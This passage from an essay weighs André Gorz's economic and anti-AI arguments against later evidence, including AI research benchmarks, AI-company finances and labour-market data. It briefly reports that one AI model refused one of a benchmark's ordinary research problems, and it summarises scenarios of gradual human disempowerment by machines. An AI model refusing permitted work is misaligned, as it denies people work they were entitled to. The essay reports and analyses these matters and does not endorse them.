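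Gorz cites financial figures as evidence that capitalism has already reached this limit. He reports that half of American companies' profits came from financial operations, and that financial assets doubled in about six years, from 80 to 160 trillion dollars. The French text puts the later figure at three times world output and the English text at three to four times. Three is about right for 2007. The French text also mistakenly says that the 500 large firms of the Standard & Poor's index hold "on average" 631 billion dollars in cash, which would add up to about 315 trillion, nearly twice all the financial assets he counts. The other 2007 essay gives a plausible 643 billion for the 500 firms together. Gorz took the growth in financial assets as a sign that capital could no longer find profitable uses in production. This is weak evidence for an internal limit, because such totals normally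 include government bonds and ordinary bank deposits, which are not capital that has failed to find a productive use. Investment in buildings, machines and other fixed assets has also stayed at about a quarter of world output over the same period.

The external limit is the climate, and here Gorz has a stronger case. He expected world output to triple or quadruple by 2050, and said that carbon dioxide emissions had to fall by 85 per cent to keep warming below 2°C. Emissions per unit of output would then have to fall by at least 95 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year. In 2007 the United Nations climate panel gave a range of 50 to 85 per cent for the cut in total emissions, but even a 50 per cent cut required emissions per unit of output to fall by more than 4 per cent a year. They have fallen by roughly 2 per cent a year since then, and total emissions have risen. Gorz concluded that output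 itself must shrink, that capitalism cannot survive without growth, and that the exit from it will therefore happen one way or another. His argument does not show that the exit is inevitable, since a capitalist economy can also miss the target and carry on in a hotter world.

Gorz saw two ways out of capitalism. In the French text the first is a "war socialism", in which a dictatorial bureaucracy rations goods and allocates resources. In the English version it is a war economy, and Gorz adds that the exit will be either "civilized or barbarous". The civilised exit is self-production. People would make much of what they consume in local cooperatives, share designs freely, and agree on how much is enough, which they cannot do while their employers need them to buy more. Gorz connects this more closely to *L'immatériel* in the English version, where he writes that rent can be ten to fifty times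 the production cost of everyday goods such as trainers and T-shirts, and that firms are gradually losing their monopoly on supply as the immaterial part of goods grows.

The tools for this were to be "fabbers", small computer-controlled workshops that fit in a van and can make almost any solid object from a digital design. Gorz took much of this from the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann, who listed 38 products that people need for an attractive life and thought neighbourhood workshops could make them all with less labour than industry uses. Bergmann imagined towns telling multinationals, "We don't need you!" Some critics feared that companies would cut wages because people would need less money. Gorz expected the opposite, since people who need less money can refuse bad jobs. He accepted Bergmann's view that the workshops might spread peacefully and gradually, but he wanted a transnational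 movement behind them that aimed to abolish wage labour.

### What became of the forecasts

His warning about debt was the most successful. The French text describes banks drawing household savings into property investments that depended on ever-rising house prices, and predicts a chain of bank failures and a long depression if prices fell. Lehman Brothers collapsed a year later. Gorz deserves credit for the mechanism more than for the timing, because American house prices had been falling since 2006 and the credit markets had seized up in August 2007. He also predicted longer slumps and weaker recoveries. Growth after 2009 was slow, but the American expansion lasted more than ten years, the longest on record, and the 2020 recession lasted two months.

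Gorz was also right about encyclopaedias. He wrote that Wikipedia was "out-cooperating" the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which ended its print edition in 2012, though the company survives by selling digital and educational products. But an encyclopaedia is an unusually easy case, since volunteers need only a computer and spare time to write one.

Material goods have been much harder to produce this way. A decent 3D printer now costs a few hundred dollars, and in spring 2020 hobbyists used theirs to make large numbers of face shields for hospitals. People print prototypes, spare parts and toys, but not refrigerators or telephones, which need motors, chips and refined materials from very large plants. Designs did not always stay open either. The American firm MakerBot started in 2009 with open designs, closed them in 2012 and sold itself to a larger manufacturer the next year. Gorz would have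 recognised the pattern, but it counts against his expectation that fabbers would free production from capital's control.

In 2003 Gorz expected a consumption currency within twenty years, but no country has introduced one. South Korea came closest in 2020, when the government gave every household emergency relief, mostly as card credit or vouchers that expired at the end of August. Duboin's scheme also had an expiry date, but the South Korean state financed the relief from its budget, and shopkeepers received ordinary money.

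The Brazilian figure looks like a misunderstanding. Gorz writes that people had "self-produced" three quarters of all the computers made in Brazil in 2004 and 2005, and he links this to a government programme that supported recycling and free culture. Industry estimates for those years attribute nearly three quarters to the grey market, in which small shops assembled unbranded computers from imported and often smuggled parts and sold them for cash. Gorz very probably got the figure second-hand. The shops made computers to sell, which is the opposite of self-production, and they lost much of their market after the government cut taxes on cheap computers in 2005.

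### Companies and free software

Linux now runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, on most cloud servers and, through Android, on most smartphones. Companies pay for most of its development. The Linux Foundation reported in 2017 that developers known to be unpaid had made about 8 per cent of recent changes to the Linux kernel, while Intel's employees had made 13 per cent. IBM bought Red Hat, which sells support for free software, for 34 billion dollars in 2019.

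This refutes the view that volunteers write most free software. A programmer at Intel may enjoy the work and want other programmers' respect, but Intel pays the salary and chooses the projects. It also weakens Gorz's claim that capital can profit from knowledge only by making it scarce. Intel and IBM pay people to write code that their competitors may copy, because sharing the cost of a common tool is cheaper than building their own. They make their money on things that remain scarce, such as chips, data centres and expert support.

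Gorz's idea that firms exploit free resources they did not produce has held up better. In 2014 programmers discovered a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted the traffic of a large part of the web. Its developers received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations, and only one worked on it full-time. Large technology companies began to fund it only after the flaw became public. The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that writing the most widely used free software once would cost about 4 billion dollars, but that companies would have to spend 8.8 trillion if each had to write its own version of what it uses.

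Gorz made a testable prediction that free goods would shrink the market, beginning with software and culture and spreading from there. Testing it avoids counting all evidence in his favour, with volunteers as proof of the exit from capitalism and corporate funding as proof of capture. In software, where conditions were most favourable, free programs have spread further than he could have hoped, but the industry that sells software and computing services has grown enormously by building on them.

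## Gorz on artificial intelligence, and AI as a test of his argument

The last chapter of *L'immatériel*, *… Ou vers une civilisation posthumaine ?* (Gorz, 2003), describes how the hopes of the previous chapter could fail. Gorz argues that a "knowledge society" may turn out to be an ignorant one, in which most people know more and more but understand less and less. He blames a split between formal knowledge and lived know-how. He treats artificial intelligence as the extreme case of that split, an attempt to have thought without a living person.

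### Problems, needs and bodies

Gorz defines intelligence as a set of abilities that cannot exist separately, such as learning, judging, imagining and coping with the unforeseen. They develop only because a person needs them in order to get something. Without feelings and desires, he writes, only analysis, calculation and memory remain, which he calls machine intelligence.

Gorz traces the idea of bodiless thought back to mathematics. The philosopher Edmund Husserl argued in 1936 that mathematical method makes thinkers set aside whatever a calculation does not require. Twenty years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon got a computer to prove a theorem from a famous treatise on logic, and the founders of AI concluded that the mind was a kind of program.

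Gorz concedes that machines can sort, coordinate and remember more information than people can, faster and more reliably, and that they can be far better at calculating and predicting. They can even interpret, if somebody has already defined the connections of meaning unambiguously. But he argues that the founders of AI never asked who defines the problems, who tells the important from the trivial, or who chooses a goal and revises it when something unexpected happens. Gorz thinks people can do this because they have been hungry, frightened and hopeful since birth. He takes from Sartre the idea that consciousness always lacks something, and argues that this lack first sets intelligence in motion. In his view, nobody can write this lack into software, because the brain is a living organ that keeps reprogramming itself.

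This leaves open whether a machine could ever be intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who wanted to copy minds into computers, ended up imagining an intelligence that spreads through the universe like timeless radiation. Gorz took this as accidental proof that a mind without a body has nothing to want. He concluded that artificial intelligence would require artificial life, meaning machines that maintain, repair and reproduce themselves. He saw researchers turning to robotics for this reason.

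### Power without purpose

Gorz thinks capital and science are allies in this project because they resemble each other. Money can buy anything and theoretical knowledge can serve any end, so both are forms of power not tied to any particular purpose. He argues that capital and science pursue this power for its own sake, and that the habit of calculation prevents both from questioning its purpose. Capital also has its own aim of replacing what nature provides free with something it can sell, and Gorz points to the existing markets in sperm, eggs, genes and surrogate motherhood. He expects the alliance to start breaking down, since capital will always need science, but scientists who had created self-sustaining machines might no longer need capital.

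The description suits capital better than science, because an investor can switch from one industry to another, while a researcher working on a malaria vaccine has a definite purpose. Gorz's evidence about science consists largely of startling quotations from a few futurists, and he is careless with some of them. For example, he writes that Alan Turing declared in 1963 that human souls can be transferred to machines, but Turing died in 1954. Turing had written only that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

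Harribey asks how Gorz could have made his ecological criticism of capitalism without the reports of climate scientists. Christophe Fourel and Cédric Vilani, who wrote the preface to the 2026 edition, answer that Gorz denounced the misuse of science, not science itself. Harribey finds this distinction hard to see in the chapter, and he is mostly right. Gorz does exempt ecology, as the only science that tries to understand living things in order to spare them, but ecologists use mathematics too.

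Gorz took the chapter's most alarming scenario from a book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quotes at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would gradually cede decisions to machines without noticing, because the world would become too complex for them to manage. If anybody kept control, it would be a tiny elite, which would no longer need other people's labour and could exterminate them or keep them like domestic animals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar drift, but attribute it to competition between institutions and think the elite may lose control as well. Gorz considered Kaczynski's reasoning tight, but thought many of the prophecies about a post-human future would probably prove to be "infantile fantasies".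 This did not reassure him, because others could pursue the same aims by other means, above all genetic engineering.

### Hetero-technique

Kurzweil promised that "we" would enlarge our minds with artificial neurons, and Gorz asks who "we" are. When people practise the piano or memorise poems, they work on themselves, and the new ability becomes theirs as they acquire it. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk called this autotechnique, and for Gorz it is the production of the self. Gorz classes genetic engineering and AI as hetero-techniques, in which specialists design a change and apply it to a person who only receives or buys it. Kurzweil expected people to learn a foreign language almost instantly by having it transferred to their brains. Gorz wonders how a brain altered this way would speak Chinese with a Swede's mouth, or play the piano with a boxer's hands.

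His most serious example is a child whose parents have chosen its genes. Following Jürgen Habermas, he argues that such a child could never be sure whether its inclinations were its own. The harm would occur even if the genes had no effect, because the parents would raise the child to fit the traits they had chosen.

Language implants are not yet on sale, but the concept also applies to chatbots, which have been tested experimentally. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils mathematics exercises, some with a chatbot and some without. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken alone. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers did even better in practice, and about as well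 as the control group in the exam. Gorz's worry was justified for the ordinary chatbot, but he was wrong to treat AI as a hetero-technique by nature, since changing the instructions to the same model was enough to leave the learning to the pupils.

*Desarrollo tecnológico capitalista y heterotecnia en André Gorz* (Lizárraga-Gómez, 2024) treats hetero-technique as the summary of Gorz's whole position and connects it with UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI. It also presents hetero-technique as a stage that follows "allotechnique", the subject of the closing pages of *L'Immatériel*. Gorz does not arrange the terms in this order. Hetero-technique concerns what specialists do to a person, whereas allotechnique, a word Gorz takes from Sloterdijk, concerns how people treat things.

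According to Sloterdijk, people have practised *allotechnique* since the Neolithic, forcing nature to serve purposes foreign to it. Then they discovered that nature contains information, as in genes and self-organising systems. This made possible *homéotechnique*, which cooperates with what things already are or could become by themselves. Sloterdijk counts intelligent machines among the signs of this change, so the chapter ends with a more hopeful view of them than Gorz has taken so far. But Sloterdijk also expects people who are used to domination to apply the new techniques in the old spirit, and to fail in the long run. Gorz doubts that their failure will by itself change how anyone thinks, and warns that it may first bring monsters and the end of the human race. He closes the book by asking who will fight the necessary "battle of the mind".

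### Judgement without hunger

Gorz was attacking programs that people write by hand, rule by rule. Today's developers instead adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a model can predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it further by rewarding success at tasks. Nobody has to define the connections of meaning beforehand. To use Gorz's favourite example, the model learns from speech rather than from a grammar book.

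AI models weaken Gorz's claim that a firm can never own lived know-how. Their weights capture some of what programmers, lawyers and doctors learnt by doing, where it left traces in their writing, and a company can own and copy the weights like any other file. Gorz has no category for know-how that can be separated from the people who acquired it. His account fits better where practice leaves few records, as with a joiner's feel for wood.

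*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide what to try next and what to conclude from the result, an ability close to those Gorz denied to machines. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test only proposed and interpreted experiments, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the problems, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach a comparable score with less than half the computing time.

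Gorz's claim is therefore wrong as a limit on what machines can do. To choose a good experiment, a researcher has to tell what matters from what doesn't and change course when results are surprising. The model, which has never been hungry, did this more efficiently than specialists.

It did not do everything better. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. They also looked for submissions containing a component with no precedent in the literature. They found none among the 540 model submissions they classified and none among the human submissions,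 so people and models did not differ on this measure.

The problems came ready-made, each with a score to maximise, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether a model can pick problems worth solving. Models may well turn out to be good at that too. Gorz could still answer that somebody had asked them to look for such problems, and that the purpose belonged to whoever asked. For him, choosing an end means caring about the outcome because one's own life is at stake, and a benchmark cannot measure this. Nor can a benchmark test his claim about lived experience. Both claims survive, but they no longer imply that any particular task is impossible for a machine.

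Gorz's mistake was to infer what judgement requires from how people acquire it. Tanuro (2026), in *Theses for an ecosocialist critique of artificial intelligence*, similarly describes intelligence as a product of the evolution of life. That is true of human intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to experience hunger and fear to acquire good judgement, since it can apparently learn a good deal from records left by people who have.

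### Who collects the rents

A trained model only partly fits the copying argument. Training one of the largest costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing. But the copy is useless without expensive chips, and every answer uses chip time and electricity, whereas a word processor costs its maker nothing extra when a customer types another page. A run of Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* cost 282 dollars on average at market prices, of which the experiments accounted for at most 100. The human experts' runs cost 9,123 dollars on the same basis. So the marginal cost of using a model can be very low compared with wages and still be well above zero.

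Lee credits Gorz with having understood, when AI was in its infancy, that the source of value would become mainly immaterial. But the largest profits in AI have gone to Nvidia, which sells hardware. Its revenue in a single quarter was 115.8 billion dollars (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), and its net income was 65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. Anthropic, which develops AI models, took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of 567 million. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

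One quarter proves little, since Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous one. Gorz could also point out that other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia makes its money from designs and software, which are formal knowledge. This is partly right, but Nvidia's customers also pay for a place in the queue for the output of a few enormously expensive factories. That output is physically scarce, because a chip factory can't be copied the way software can.

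Openly released models show which rents are fragile. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek charged about $2 for roughly 750,000 words of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its comparable model. Anyone with enough chips could now offer R1, so competition could push its price towards the cost of running it, much as Gorz would have predicted. Investors expected Nvidia to suffer too, and its market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day, but its sales have since grown enormously.

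Open models have not eliminated the developers' rents either, because the best closed models are still ahead and customers pay for that lead. Jaffe and Sherburn did not count Kimi K2.5, another openly released Chinese model, among the leading models of its time. AI companies spend heavily to keep their lead. Anthropic had committed to about 895 billion dollars in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Gorz was right that such rents are temporary, but a company can keep collecting them as long as it can afford to renew its lead.

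### Wages and abundance

Gorz feared that households would not earn enough to buy what automated industry produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output and that labour receives around 60 per cent, a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century. If AI replaces workers, they argue, household purchasing power will decline along with labour's share unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. The share is less stable than they suggest. In the US government's narrower series for non-farm businesses, it fell from over 60 per cent around 2000 to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since 1947, and most of that fall came before AI chatbots were in use.

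Economists who model full automation share part of Gorz's fear. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones. If enough harder work always remains for people, wages can rise for ever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo concludes that wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of output would approach zero. In *TasteVal*, for example, the experts were paid 119 dollars an hour for roughly 75 hours per run. If a model could replace them completely for 282 dollars a run, they could compete with it only by accepting less than 4 dollars an hour.

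Workers' share of output can fall close to zero without their wages doing the same. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and workers still receive 60, their share is only 6 per cent, but they can buy as much as before. Gorz would ask who buys the other 940 units. The owners can, mostly by investing in more machines, as when AI companies buy chips for new data centres. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1905 that capital could keep growing even if only one worker remained. Kulveit and colleagues describe a modern version, in which the economy booms while nearly all its activity serves AI operations. Falling wages could therefore ruin most people without causing the crisis of profit that Gorz expected.

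Full automation would also test the labour theory of value. If only labour creates surplus value, an economy without workers cannot yield a profit, however much it produces. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power end up with nearly all the income. Gorz could call this income tribute and say that the system was no longer capitalism, but that would only change what the system is called, and the owners would still receive the income.

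Employment data for 2025 showed nothing close to full automation, and total American employment was roughly flat. *La gauche face à l'IA* (Nastasia Hadjadji, Socialter, 2026) cites more than 150,000 American job cuts announced by employers in October 2025, as counted by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed about 31,000 of them to AI, in a country where some 1.7 million people are laid off or dismissed in an ordinary month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) reports a clearer effect in payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The loss of junior posts also matters for Gorz's argument because beginners acquire their know-how in them.

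The French philosopher Frédéric Lordon argues in *Marx va avoir raison* (À contretemps, 2026) that capitalism is about to make its own supporters, the educated professionals, dispensable, and he sees a political opening in this. He does not mention Gorz, who had hoped that disenchanted programmers would join forces with the poor. Lordon is less hopeful about such people, whom he considers too individualistic to organise themselves. His evidence that they will lose their jobs is mostly testimony from programmers.

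Others expect AI to bring abundance within capitalism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that AI will make goods very cheap by lowering the cost of labour, which is the main cost at many stages of production. Gorz made a similar argument about labour saving, but Altman presents it as good news. Altman also proposed an unconditional income, paid for by yearly taxes of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land. He estimated that it could give every American adult about 13,500 dollars a year within a decade, slightly more than the official poverty line for a single person at the time. Because the plan taxes property, it would not depend on wages and consumption, the shrinking tax base that led Gorz to give up on taxation. It would still need a government willing to tax the country's most powerful companies every year. Kulveit and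 colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, since it would no longer depend on their labour.
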